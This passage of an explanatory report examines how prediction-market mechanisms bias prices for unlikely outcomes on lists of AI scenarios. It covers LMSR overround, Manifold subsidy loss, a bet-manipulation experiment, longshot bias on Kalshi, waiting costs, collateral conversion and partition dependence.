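and each answer opens at 5.25%. The surcharge matters most for long shots. If the other 19 answers stay equal, traders can't push the price of the twentieth below α ln 19, or about 0.25%, even if they all think it impossible. To recover πᵢ from a displayed price, a reader should subtract the same number of points from every answer. Dividing by the total would leave long shots too high.

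The overround also stops some sceptics from trading. Anyone who could sell one share of every answer for a total of 105 cents would make a sure profit, so Li and Vaughan allow only purchases. A trader who doubts the plateau has to buy the other 19 answers, which cost 19 × 5.25 = 99.75 cents. If she gives the plateau a 1% chance, that bundle is worth only 99 cents to her, so she doesn't trade. At the opening prices, a trader who gives the plateau a chance between 0.25% and 5.25% and considers the other answers equally likely has no reason to trade.

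Li and Vaughan use the size of this range of beliefs to measure how much information a market loses. A designer can accept a wider range for a better chance of profit, but the market maker will profit only if there is also enough trading and enough disagreement among traders.

Depth grows slowly when the overround is small. At an overround of 5%, the program must count 20,000 shares of every answer as already sold for b to start at 334. Traders must then buy another 20,000 complete sets, for 21,000 units, to double b. At an overround of 20%, they could double it with 6,000 units. The sponsor risks at most 1,000 units in both cases. If her question attracts few traders, she is unlikely to get both a small overround and depth that responds to trading.

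### Why some property has to go

Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014) proved in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework* that no market maker that sets its prices from past trades alone can have all five of these properties: the sponsor's loss has a limit; no trader can make a sure profit; buying a bundle never makes it cheaper; depth keeps growing as trading increases; and the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks towards zero as trading increases.

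| Design | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cost function, such as the LMSR | Growing depth |
| Li and Vaughan's buy-only market | Shrinking gap between buying and selling prices |
| Othman and Sandholm's market maker that turns profits into depth | Buying never makes a bundle cheaper |
| Abernethy and colleagues' own "perspective market" | Buying never makes a bundle cheaper |

The proof constructs a series of trades that would ruin a market maker with the other four properties. If depth keeps growing, after enough trading somebody can buy any number of copies of some bundle, paying at least a fixed amount less per copy than the bundle might pay out. The market maker has no past profit to cover the difference, because the other properties prevent it from having charged earlier traders more than their shares might pay. The amount it can lose therefore grows with the number of copies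 bought. The theorem doesn't cover market makers that also use outside information, such as the time left or prices on other sites.

Giving up a property can also break code that relies on it. The blockchain prediction market Foresight used the liquidity-sensitive LMSR, but its contracts still let anyone turn one unit into a complete set, meaning one share of each outcome. Cantina's *Foresight Contracts*, a security audit, shows how to exploit this. In the auditors' test, one user bought five YES and five NO shares for 12.97 units. A second user then created five complete sets for 5 units and sold them to the market maker for 10.98, for a profit of 5.98.

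Those prices are extreme, at more than 2 units for a pair worth exactly 1, but any overround larger than the trading fees creates the same opportunity. Cantina rated the flaw high severity, recommended that only the site's own market contracts be allowed to create or redeem complete sets, and lists the flaw as fixed. The auditors also found that the program failed if α was below about 1/(133n). With 20 answers and equal numbers of shares in each, avoiding that failure requires an overround of at least 2.25%.

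### Subsidies that disappear on Manifold

Manifold users can add money to a question at any time, but on multiple-choice questions much of it may never reach the pools. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* gives the example of a three-answer question that opened with 1,000 units and now stands at 80%, 10% and 10%. At those prices, the shares in its linked pools are worth 707 units. When a user adds another 1,000 units, the pooled shares' value rises by only 377, to 1,084.

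The new money pays for 1,000 complete sets, or 1,000 YES shares of each answer. The program then adds shares to each pool in proportions that leave its price unchanged:

| Answer | YES shares added | NO shares added |
|---|---|---|
| A, at 80% | 118 | 471 |
| B, at 10% | 471 | 52 |
| C, at 10% | 471 | 52 |

A NO share of A is the same as one YES share of B plus one of C. If we count NO shares this way, the additions use about 995 YES shares of B and 995 of C, but only 222 of A. The program discards the other 778 YES shares of A, so neither the user nor Manifold gets them. At 80 cents each, they account for nearly all of the missing 623 units.

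The waste arises because the weights in multiple-choice pools, unlike those in yes/no pools, stay fixed at one half. In the example, each pool received the same number of its more plentiful kind of share. By that rule, adding 1,000 units to the standard example with a favourite at 81% would waste about 650 of them. Adding them while all 20 answers are equal would waste none, so a sponsor does best to put in all her money at the start.

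The question's listed liquidity still rises to 2,000 units. If the question had opened with 2,000 units and then moved to the same prices, its pools would be worth 1,414 units instead of 1,084. The listed figure can therefore overstate the depth.

The site feeds an added subsidy into the pools gradually, and any part not yet fed in is also lost if a multiple-choice question settles first. The same happens on lists where several answers can win. One user added 5,500 mana to such a list about half an hour before it settled and lost at least 3,000.

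Users suggested returning the unused shares to the person who paid for them, or letting the weights change as they do on yes/no questions. The discussion still showed no fix in March 2026, and Manifold does not appear to have announced one since.

### How long an uninformed bet lasts

When little money backs a price, a trader with no relevant information can move it. Other traders then have a reason to move it back, and many economists expected them to do so quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this expectation on 817 Manifold questions, many of them about AI.

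Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers randomly assigned each question to one of three groups. In the first group, they bought enough YES shares to raise the price by five percentage points. In the second, they bought enough NO shares to lower it by five, and in the third they did nothing. These bets moved the average prices of the YES and NO groups ten points further apart. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

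The effect faded faster on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and on questions with more traders. Within a week, 47% of the change disappeared on questions that were also on Metaculus, compared with 23% on other questions. The figure was 33% on questions with an above-median number of traders and 17% on questions with fewer. These differences fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model but are only weakly significant. Even among the quarter of questions with the most traders, 63% of the change remained after a week.

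In the model, a price change can partly persist for two reasons. Traders are cautious and have limited money, so they push the price only part of the way back. They may also take the new price as evidence and change their beliefs. In a simulation with 11 traders who had 100 units each and learned nothing from the price, about 40% of the change disappeared. More of it disappeared when there were more traders, and none did when traders simply believed the market price.

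The model of Dudík and colleagues gives a similar result for the LMSR. If traders don't learn from the price, a fraction b/(T + b) of an uninformed bet's effect on the log-odds lasts. Moving the price costs more in a deeper market, but other traders also need more money to correct it. Rasooly and Rozzi likewise expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a very large market, though they have not tested this.

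In a follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025, they made similar bets on 110 Manifold questions that used a currency convertible to dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups shrank but remained on every day they recorded, up to six days after the bets. Among questions with trading in the previous 24 hours, 43% of the change disappeared, compared with 51% in the play-money experiment. Real money didn't seem to make much difference, although the samples were small.

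Earlier field studies found much shorter-lived effects. Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But races finish soon after the betting, and bettors may broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be. A question about the distant future of AI won't be settled soon, and there is no such agreement about its odds.

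Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would settle after 2025, because very long-running questions are less typical of other platforms. They noted that such questions may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also excluded questions where moving the price five points in either direction would cost more than 200 mana, then worth about two dollars, which removed many questions priced near 0% or 100%. The experiment is good evidence that the effects of small random bets on prices can last, but it doesn't measure how long an unlikely scenario would stay at 2% after someone doubled its price from 1%.

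### Who pays

Manifold has sometimes paid the creation fee that provides a question's first subsidy. According to *market details*, a page from the site's older documentation, it did so for a user's free daily question. For a time, the company also added mana to the pools of questions that met certain criteria. This category of subsidized questions disappeared in 2024, according to a user's post, *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025). The depth of a question now depends more on how much its author or another user will spend.

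Real-money order books have no sponsor of this kind. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that people actively supply liquidity there for profit, whereas a cost function builds it into the market's design. An unlikely scenario will therefore have depth only if somebody expects to earn money by quoting prices for it.

Delphi, Gensyn's blockchain prediction market, uses outside investors' money to cover the market maker's losses. Traders bet on which of several AI models will win a machine-learning competition, and an LMSR sets the prices. Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)* explains that investors put tokens into a shared vault, which pays the winners if the market maker owes more than it has collected. In return, the investors receive the trading fees and any profit.

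If a market maker can lose at most L and charges a fee rate f, its fees cover the maximum loss once trading reaches L/f. Gensyn's example has ten models, a maximum loss of 40,000 tokens and a 1% fee. If traders exchange 8 million tokens, the vault collects 80,000 in fees and still gains 40,000 in the worst case. In that case it would break even at 4 million, which is 100 times the maximum loss. On the same terms, a list of AI scenarios with a subsidy of 1,000 units would need 100,000 units of trading to cover the subsidy. A competition with frequent new results might attract that much, but a question open for ten years with little news probably won't.

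The fee also discourages traders from correcting low prices that should be even lower. A trader who owns no shares of a model priced at 1% can bet against it by buying shares of all the others for 99 cents. A 1% fee raises the cost to 99.99 cents, and the shares pay at most one token in total. She therefore has almost no reason to push the price below 1%, though someone who already owns the model's shares could still do so by selling them.

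Gensyn can also lower b, limit order sizes or pause new markets if the vault becomes too small for its risks. Investors can withdraw only during periods set by the site, which prevents them from withdrawing just before settlement.

Two recent papers treat depth as an investment and study its returns. In *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), a liquidity provider loses money to informed traders and earns it back from other trades. Each additional unit of depth recovers less than the one before, so the most profitable depth is limited. *Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow* (2026) studies when the sponsor of an LMSR could earn back her money from uninformed traders. Neither paper implies that such investors will provide as much depth as an accurate forecast requires.

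Several investors can support the same market by running their market makers in parallel. Ten LMSRs with b = 33.4 each are equivalent to one with b = 334. But *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (Bhaskara, Frongillo and Papireddygari, 2025) argues that with three or more outcomes, a single number like b can't describe every kind of depth. Describing them all takes a matrix, because a market can be deep for one combination of bets and shallow for another. Under the paper's protocol, an investor could put most of her money behind bets between a plateau and an international halt, and leave other investors to fund the remaining scenarios.

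## Why prices near zero can stay too high

Under the LMSR, a sceptic who lowers an answer from 1% to 0.1% ties up 769 units to earn 3. A larger subsidy raises both figures in proportion, so the return stays the same and even a deep market can overprice unlikely answers. The price can stay too high because the site allows no lower one, settlement is far off, fees and effort outweigh the small gain, or people like cheap bets at long odds. It helps to know which reason applies, since the wait for settlement, for instance, could explain a high price on a question about 2036 but hardly on one that closes next week.

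### The smallest price a trader can offer

Manifold accepts standing offers only at whole percentages from 1% to 99%, and yes/no questions must open within the same range. A trader who thinks an event has a 0.1% chance therefore can't leave an offer at 0.5%. The pools for yes/no questions also seem to have a minimum price. Manifold's documentation reproduces the data for a 2024 question on whether Tesla's share price would reach $275. The question had 501 traders and settled NO, and the balances left in its pool give a price of exactly 1%, which is where trading would stop if the software didn't allow lower prices.

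On Polymarket, prices usually move in steps of 1 cent or 0.1 cents, according to Polymarket's *Markets & Events*. The step shrinks to 0.1 cents when a price falls below 4 cents or rises above 96 cents, according to PolySimulator's *Get Tick Size*. The lowest possible offer for a typical long shot is therefore 0.1 cents.

Kalshi used to allow only whole-cent prices, from 1 to 99 cents. According to Kalshi's *Subpenny Pricing*, it introduced smaller steps to make prices more accurate for events whose chances are close to 0% or 100%. Kalshi's *Fixed Point Migration*, updated on 25 November 2026, describes a separate price grid for each market, with steps between 0.01 cents and 1 cent. Most of the newer grids have finer steps below 10 cents and above 90 cents. Combination bets, which depend on several events, have steps of 0.01 cents when the price is below 1 cent.

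| Site | Lowest price a trader can offer, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manifold | 1% |
| Polymarket | usually 0.1 cents for a long shot |
| Kalshi | 0.01 cents to 1 cent, depending on the market |

If a list has 20 answers and 19 of them are long shots trading at a minimum price of 1 cent, those 19 together take up 19 percentage points of probability, even if everyone thinks they are all practically impossible. With a minimum of 0.1 cents, they take up 1.9 points. Price limits can therefore explain much of the overpricing on Manifold and in Kalshi's older data, but they can't explain why an answer on Polymarket stays at 2%.

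### What waiting costs

Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance, its market settles in five years, and a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere. One unit paid in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or 0.822 units, today. A NO share has a 99.9% chance of paying out, so it is worth 0.999 × 0.822 = 0.821 now. Buying it makes sense only if it costs less than that, which requires the YES price to be above 17.9%. A YES share is worth 0.001 × 0.822, so buying it makes sense only below 0.08%. At any price in between, a trader who cares only about expected money does better to invest elsewhere at 4%.

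In general, let c be the chance of the event and d today's value of one unit paid at settlement. No outsider has a reason to trade at prices between

cd and 1 − (1 − c)d.

The width of this band is 1 − d, whatever the chance of the event. But its position matters a great deal:

| Time to settlement, at 4% interest | Band if the chance is 0.1% | Band if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.10% to 0.21% | 49.9% to 50.1% |
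| 1 year | 0.10% to 3.9% | 48.1% to 51.9% |
| 5 years | 0.08% to 17.9% | 41.1% to 58.9% |
| 10 years | 0.07% to 32.5% | 33.8% to 66.2% |

When the true chance is around 50%, the band extends equally far above and below it, so errors may cancel out over many questions. When the true chance is near zero, almost all of the band lies above it.

Where the price sits within the band depends on the opening price and any trades since. In the standard example, every answer opens at 5%. If one of them really has a 0.1% chance, nobody gains by lowering its price from 5% until about 15 months before settlement. If its price is already down to 1%, nobody gains by lowering it further until the last 12 weeks.

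People who already own YES shares get cash straight away when they sell, so they should be willing to sell far below 5%. But when a market maker opens a question at 5%, its pool holds all the shares, so there may be no such owners.

The assumed 4% is also modest. Mana can't earn bank interest, so a Manifold user compares a bet with other bets on the site. If she can make 20% a year on those, the band for the five-year question reaches 60%.

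Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025) applies this reasoning to Polymarket. In June 2024, the site's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky in the presidential election, and Neyman thought the true chance was about 1%. Anyone who bought NO shares at 93.5 cents could expect 99 cents in November, a return of about 16% a year. Neyman concluded that traders were passing this up to keep cash free for other election bets.

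The essay's title refers to a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where YES cost about 3 cents. With nine months left and interest at 4%, a YES share that was certain to lose could still trade at 2.9 cents. Neyman's explanation for why anyone would buy one, quoted in Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, is that buyers expected other traders to run short of cash later. If holders of NO shares then sold them to free their money, the price of YES might double to 6 cents, and the buyers could profit even if the event became no more likely.

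Older data also fit the idea that waiting raises low prices. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a 2013 study of InTrade by Page and Clemen, which found that contracts far from closing were too expensive for unlikely events and too cheap for likely ones. Prices close to closing did not differ significantly from the rate at which the events happened.

### Interest and loans

A site can narrow the band by paying interest on the money in open bets. If traders require a 4% annual return, a NO share held for five years must return 21.7% more than it cost. If the site pays 3% a year on the stake, the bet itself has to return only 5.7% more, and the top of the band falls from 17.9% to 5.5%; if the site pays 4%, the band disappears.

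Interest-free loans have a similar effect. If the site lends a trader 90% of her stake as soon as she bets and takes the loan back at settlement, only a tenth of her stake is tied up, and the top of the band falls to 2.2%.

Manifold has offered loans of this kind. Two positions in its documentation, both from March 2023, carry loans of exactly 11.4157619136% of the stake. A trader would have received this much after six days if the site lent her 2% of the remaining stake each day. At that rate, she would have about half her money back after 34 days and practically all of it after a year. A five-year NO bet would then be worthwhile at any price above about 0.75%. The rate may have changed since 2023.

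A reader interpreting a low price on a distant question should check how much interest the site pays on open bets, or how much it lends against them. On a five-year question, whether the site pays 4% interest or none can affect the price far more than whether the outcome has a 0.1% or a 1% chance.

### Fees and small rewards

Kalshi charges a trader who accepts somebody else's offer 0.07 × P(1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and rounds the total up. The fee is highest at 50 cents, where it is $1.75 for 100 contracts. At 99 cents, the fee for 100 contracts is 7 cents, but 100 NO contracts bought at that price can earn at most $1, so the fee takes about 7% of the largest possible gain.

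A YES buyer at 1 cent pays the same fee, which is also about 7% of her stake. After fees, YES at 1 cent is worth buying if the chance is above 1.07%, and NO at 99 cents is worth buying if it is below 0.93%, so the gap is narrow. Kalshi's fee discourages sceptics much less than Gensyn's 1% fee on the money spent, which at this price leaves a buyer of the opposite bundle almost no profit even if the bundle wins.

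A fee rounded up to 1 cent takes the whole gain on a single NO share bought at 99 cents. Rounding used to matter more, but Kalshi now gives rebates so that traders don't systematically overpay because of it. According to 0xinsider's *Kalshi Fees Explained*, traders whose own offers get accepted pay a quarter of the ordinary rate in some markets and nothing in the others. Polymarket has used fee coefficients of 0.01 or 0.05 since 20 November 2026, depending on the subject, and charges nothing on geopolitics. If these coefficients multiply P(1 − P) as on Kalshi, the fee takes at most 5% of a sceptic's possible gain.

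The trader's own time is probably a bigger obstacle. If an event priced at 1 cent has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 NO shares cost $990 plus a 70-cent fee, and her expected profit is $8.30. Suppose she values the time she spends reading the rules and checking the news at $50. She then needs to buy about 6,000 shares, for almost $6,000, to break even. In the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, traders on both sides put a total of $8,982 into the median contract over its life, so she may not find enough people willing to buy YES at 1 cent.

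A trader who bets against an event priced at 1% must also be nearly certain about the rules. A 1% risk that she has misread the question, or that the site settles it wrongly, cancels her entire expected gain. So 1% can be a fair price even for an event that everybody thinks is impossible.

### How cheap contracts performed on Kalshi

Waiting costs little in the last days before a market closes, so prices from that period are useful for finding other causes of overpricing. Bürgi and colleagues collected these prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts with at least $1,000 of trading, from the site's opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each contract, they recorded the last price and the prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both the YES and the NO side of each trade, they had 313,972 prices, about a third of them between 1 and 10 cents.

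Contracts with higher prices won more often, and forecasts improved as closing approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. This pattern is called longshot bias, and it means that low-priced outcomes happen less often than their prices imply. If the loss were the same at every price up to 10 cents, 2-cent contracts would win about 0.8% of the time and 5-cent contracts about 2%.

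The other causes can explain only part of that loss. Ten days of interest at 4% a year raises the top of the no-trade band by about 0.1 cents, and fees take at most 7% of a cheap contract's price. The one-cent floor matters more. An event with a 0.1% chance could not trade below 1 cent in this period, so anyone who bought it lost 90% on average. The floor stops sellers from undercutting each other, but a trade also needs a buyer willing to pay ten times what the contract is worth.

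Impatience doesn't explain the losses either. Takers, who accept existing offers, lost 31.5% on the average contract, and makers, who post offers and wait, lost 9.6%. Takers bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less, but makers also lost money on the ones they bought, even though they chose their own prices and paid no fees.

To explain this, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree and also overestimate small chances. The model fits the data best when the average trader's belief is 6% to 12% of the way from the true chance to 50%. Without this error, the model predicts that makers profit most on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened. Bürgi and colleagues call the error modest, which is true for chances around 40%, but near zero it is large relative to the true chance. If beliefs are 9% of the way to 50%, the average trader thinks an event with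 a 0.1% chance has a 4.6% chance.

In the model, the error comes from a mistaken belief, but people may also buy cheap contracts for fun, as they buy lottery tickets, while knowing roughly how bad the odds are. We can't tell these explanations apart from prices and results alone. Some buyers want to raise the price because they have bet on it in another market. Polymarket ran a second market on whether the price in its market on Christ's return would climb above 5%, and Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports the lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that people pushed up that price to win their bets in the second market.

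Market makers on Kalshi profit when traders bet too much on YES, according to Bartlett and O'Hara (2026). This income covers their losses to better-informed traders. Overpriced long shots therefore help pay for the market's liquidity, and market makers, who are best placed to correct these prices, have little reason to do so.

A preference for YES matters especially on lists where only one answer can win. For these lists, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profit on 81,951 YES prices. The line implies that YES shares were overpriced by about 1.7 cents at a price of 5 cents, 0.9 cents at 50 cents and 0.2 cents at 90 cents. Even favourites were overpriced, so the pattern is partly an overround rather than a pure longshot bias. The line is also unreliable near zero, since at 1 cent it implies a negative chance of winning. Still, an error of a cent or two, which is trivial for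 a favourite, can be most of a long shot's price.

### Does the bias disappear in larger markets?

Bürgi and colleagues sorted the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all of them, including the most heavily traded, where professional traders might be expected to profit enough to remove it. The bias was strongest in the group with the least trading but hardly differed between the other four. It was no weaker in contracts with larger individual trades. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, which may mean that traders are learning, though part of one year is limited evidence.

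Makers who bought favourites, at 50 cents or more, earned 2.6% on average and could often reinvest within days. But the return on a single contract had a standard deviation of 33%, and only small amounts were available at the best prices. In one inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, a trader could have spent only $33.60 on one side and $16.80 on the other at those prices. They also suggest that traders may not have known about the pattern before anyone published it.

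Evidence from other sites is mixed. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz that found no longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees. Together with the InTrade result, this means that not all prediction markets have a longshot bias close to settlement. Kalshi's users, subjects or fees may have produced the bias there, but nobody has separated their effects.

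*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) uses a 624-gigabyte archive of Polymarket order books to describe a "longshot spread premium", in which the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is unusually wide for unlikely outcomes. Polymarket displays the midpoint of that gap as the price, so the price can look too high even if nobody has overpaid. Correcting such a price with the loss rates from Kalshi would be a mistake, because those rates come from completed trades.

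There is less evidence of this sort from Manifold. The *Extreme Probabilities Project*, a Manifold user's proposal on Manifund for better markets on near-certain events, says that prices rarely express more than about 95% confidence and that distortions appear from about 90%. This is an experienced user's judgement, not a measurement. It fits both the cost of waiting and the limits on offers, and since Manifold uses play money, the desire for real money can't fully explain high prices for long shots.

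None of these data sets is mainly about AI. The Kalshi markets in the study most commonly stayed open for 24 hours, and typical questions were about tomorrow's temperature or the most downloaded app. People who bet on AI scenarios ten years ahead may overestimate small chances more or less than people who bet on the weather.

### Fifteen answers at 1%

Pricing one answer at 1% when its true chance is 0.1% is a small error in absolute terms, but such errors add up on a long list. Suppose 15 answers in the standard example are stuck at 1%, each with a true chance of 0.1%. Together they take up 15 percentage points instead of 1.5, so the five leading answers are priced 13.5 points too low in total.

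| | True chance | Price if the site keeps the total at 100% | Price if the total is 113.5% and a reader divides by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 15 long shots | 0.1% | 1% | 0.88% |
| Favourite | 60% | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| Other four answers together | 38.5% | 33.2% | 33.9% |

The middle column assumes that the leading answers all shrink by the same percentage. In both cases, a scenario with a 60% chance is priced only slightly above 50%. Prices can add up to 100% and still be wrong, because overpriced long shots leave the favourites underpriced. Dividing each price by the total doesn't help much either, since the long shots are ten times too high and the division lowers them by only 12%.

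The error also grows with the number of long shots listed. If the question's creator had listed five instead of 15, each also stuck at 1%, the leading answers would have lost only 4.5 points.

### One deposit for many NO shares

A trader who sees that all 15 answers are priced too high can buy one NO share in each at 0.99 units, for a total of 14.85 units. Only one answer can win, so at least 14 of her NO shares will pay out one unit each. She therefore risks only 0.85 units, and a site can return the other 14 to her immediately.

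Polymarket's negative-risk markets let a trader exchange NO shares in several answers for cash and YES shares in the others. For one NO share in each of 15 answers, she receives 14 dollars and one YES share in each of the other five. Her bet amounts to holding these five YES shares, since she wins if one of the five leading answers does.

| Betting against 15 answers at 1% | Separate NO shares | After conversion |
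|---|---|---|
| Money tied up | 14.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected profit | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Expected return over five years | 0.9% | 15.9% |
| Expected return per year | 0.18% | 3.0% |

The conversion raises her return more than sixteenfold, to 3.0% a year, but she can get 4% from a bank. On these figures, she would start to correct the prices when 3.8 years remain, instead of waiting until the last 12 weeks as she would with separate NO shares.

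Conversion also lowers the long-shot prices that the wait for payout can sustain. Without it, each long shot on a five-year question has its own band, which reaches up to 17.9%, whereas with it one band applies to the whole group. The five leading answers together have a 98.5% chance, worth 81 cents today, so a trader buys them as soon as the 15 long shots total more than 19%, or about 1.3% each. On a five-year list with shared collateral and no interest, one would therefore expect a price of about 1% on each of many unlikely scenarios, even if every trader knows that the true chances are 0.1%.

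### Unlikely events that are not on one list

The conversion works because at most one answer can win. But a treaty, a fall in investment and an accident at a laboratory could all happen, so NO shares in three separate questions about them could all lose. *Prediction market design for betting on many highly improbable events*, a thread on a forum for Ethereum researchers, discusses a design meant to save money in such cases too.

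It splits each unit of money into a "No to all" share and one YES share for each event. If none of the events happens, the "No to all" share pays one unit. If one or more happen, their YES shares divide the unit equally. The total payout therefore never exceeds one unit.

If 15 independent events are each priced at 1%, a "No to all" share costs 0.99¹⁵, or 86 cents, and earns 14 cents if none of them happens. Buying a separate NO share on each event costs $14.85 and earns at most 15 cents. If the true chance of each event is 0.1%, the expected return is 14.5% on the "No to all" share and 0.9% on the separate shares.

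The drawback of this saving is that the price of a YES share no longer equals the chance of its event. If two events have chances a and b, the first YES share is worth a(1 − b/2), because it pays only half if both happen. The difference is negligible for chances around 1% but not for more likely events. In an example from the thread, three YES shares cost 20, 40 and 30 cents, while the chances of their events are 38%, 65% and 53%.

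These conversions assume that the events are independent. A participant in the thread asked whether correlation would make the prices hard to interpret, and it can make them ambiguous. If two events have a 1% chance each and always happen together, each YES share pays half a unit with a 1% chance, so it costs 0.5 cents, and "No to all" costs 99 cents. Two independent events with chances of about 0.5% each would produce the same three prices, so a reader who assumed independence would estimate each event at about half its true chance. The reply in the thread was that failures of blockchain software mostly have separate causes. That is less convincing for AI, where a sudden jump in capabilities could cause several unlikely events at once.

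Another participant pointed out that somebody could add an event that he secretly controls. Everyone else thinks the event is unlikely, so he buys its YES shares cheaply and then makes it happen. He takes part of the pot, and anyone who had correctly predicted another event gets less. Nobody can detect this from market prices in advance, so somebody has to decide which events to admit.

Hanson's market over all combinations of events avoids dividing the pot. In *Combos Cut Long-Shot Bias*, Hanson attributes the bias largely to the cash people need to bet on favourites. In a combinatorial market, a trader who pays $99 for a claim to $100 if A happens can then stake that claim on B at the same odds, which gives her about $101 if both happen. After ten such bets, she has a claim to about $109.50 if all ten events happen, for the same $99. If each event really has a 99.9% chance, her expected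 gain is 9.5%, compared with 0.9% for a single bet.

She loses everything if any of the ten fails, so her tolerance for risk limits how much she bets this way. Hanson thinks this is right, because both sides could then bet up to the risk they are willing to take, and the cash needed to bet would no longer favour the long shot. A commenter asked who would take the other side of an obscure combination. In Hanson's design, a subsidised market maker always does, though a simple version can compute prices for only about 30 yes/no questions.

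Kalshi uses parts of this idea. Its standard combination bets pay only if every selected result happens, and users ask market makers for a quote instead of trading with a subsidised program. In late 2026, Kalshi also added a type of cross-margined wallet for event contracts, which lets one deposit back several positions. How much this lowers the cost of betting against unlikely events depends on how Kalshi calculates the deposit. Traders save nothing if it counts each NO share at its full possible loss.

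## How the list of answers shapes the prices

Each overpriced long shot on a list leaves less probability for the leading answers, so whoever writes the list affects the prices before anyone trades. People also tend to give an event a higher total probability when the list splits it into several answers, which is called partition dependence.

### A pull towards equal shares

Partition dependence seems to come from a habit of starting with equal chances for each listed answer. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the example of next week's weather. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day may start from 1/2, because it either will or won't be. Someone asked which day will be the hottest may start from 1/7 for Sunday, although the event is the same. People who know something about the subject adjust from this starting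 point, but often not far enough.

In one of the original experiments, published by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting the job. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities and 23% when it brought the other applicants to mind. Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found most of the effects on stated probabilities again, but weaker, and they found no consistent effect when people chose between a safer and a riskier option. Trading is closer to making that choice than to stating a probability, so evidence from markets matters here.

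Suppose an answer deserves a probability p and the list has N answers. A simple formula for the judged probability is

(1 − w)p + w/N,

where w is the weight people give to equal chances. If w is 10% and the list has 20 answers, an answer that deserves 1% gets 1.4%, and one that deserves 10% gets 9.5%.

Longshot bias and partition dependence can both raise low prices, but they are different errors. Detecting longshot bias requires comparing prices with how often the outcomes happen, while partition dependence can be detected before the result is known, by comparing prices for the same event on differently divided lists. The errors also vary differently with the number of outcomes. If people overpay for cheap bets simply because they are cheap, a horse with a 5% chance should be overpriced by about the same amount in any race. Under the formula for partition dependence, its price would be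 6.5% in a field of five and 5.4% in a field of eleven.

### What happened when researchers divided the ranges differently

*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for the effect in four sets of data. In the first, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events by making and accepting offers. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four ranges, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for the other, so each group traded three answers.

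The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study gives an example about the temperature in Münster, Germany. Traders who saw "20 °C or more" as one answer priced it at 70.7%. Traders who saw it split into two answers priced 20 to 23.9 °C at 35.4% and 24 °C or more at 49.6%, a total of 85%. Over the whole experiment, dividing a range raised its total price by an average of 26.7 percentage points for financial events, 22.9 for sports and 14.9 for weather.

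With three answers on each list, the divided event has two of the three equal shares and the merged event has one, so the formula predicts a gap of w/3. That puts w at 80%, 69% and 45% for the three subjects. This assumes that the prices on each list add up to 100%. If they add up to more, the excess could account for part of the gap. But even if w were only 45% on a list of 20 AI scenarios, a scenario with a true probability of 0.1% would be priced at 2.3%.

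The second experiment lasted several weeks, so the effect isn't confined to short laboratory sessions. The 456 players bet on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports that some players saw 4–7 and 8–11 wins by the Miami Heat as separate answers, while others saw a single range of 4–11. When a range was divided, the players' own probability estimates for it were typically 20 points higher in basketball and 15 points higher in football.

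The other two data sets came from ordinary markets. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran 153 markets on economic statistics, where the traders were well-informed professionals. Prices in these markets forecast the figures adequately but were biased towards equal probabilities. In records of 6.3 million horse starts from 1992 to 2001, bettors rated long shots more highly when they ran against fewer horses, as the formula predicts.

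Other theories could explain either of these field results, because nobody varied the lists while keeping everything else the same. But Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no rival theory explains all four results. The experiments are the stronger evidence that the list itself changes prices. None of the data was about AI, so it is unknown how large the effect would be on a list of AI scenarios.

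### Why traders may not correct it

Arbitrage can remove partition dependence if people can trade both the whole and its parts. Lee, Grothe and Steyvers, in *Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies in Prediction Markets*, studied such cases on Intrade around the 2008 American elections. For about three weeks, the combined price of Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama and John Edwards winning the presidency was higher than the price of the Democratic nominee winning, often by more than five percentage points. Traders probably weren't expecting Clinton to win as an independent, though she could have in theory, because the price of "neither party" didn't rise at the time.

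Such errors were mostly brief. In the markets on which party would control the House and the Senate, the prices of "Democrat", "Republican" and "Neither" sometimes briefly totalled over 110%. Lee and colleagues also checked questions with several deadlines or thresholds, such as an air strike on Iran by a given month, and found that the prices almost always stayed in the right order. They chose heavily traded markets, so prices may be less consistent in markets with long lists of answers and few traders.

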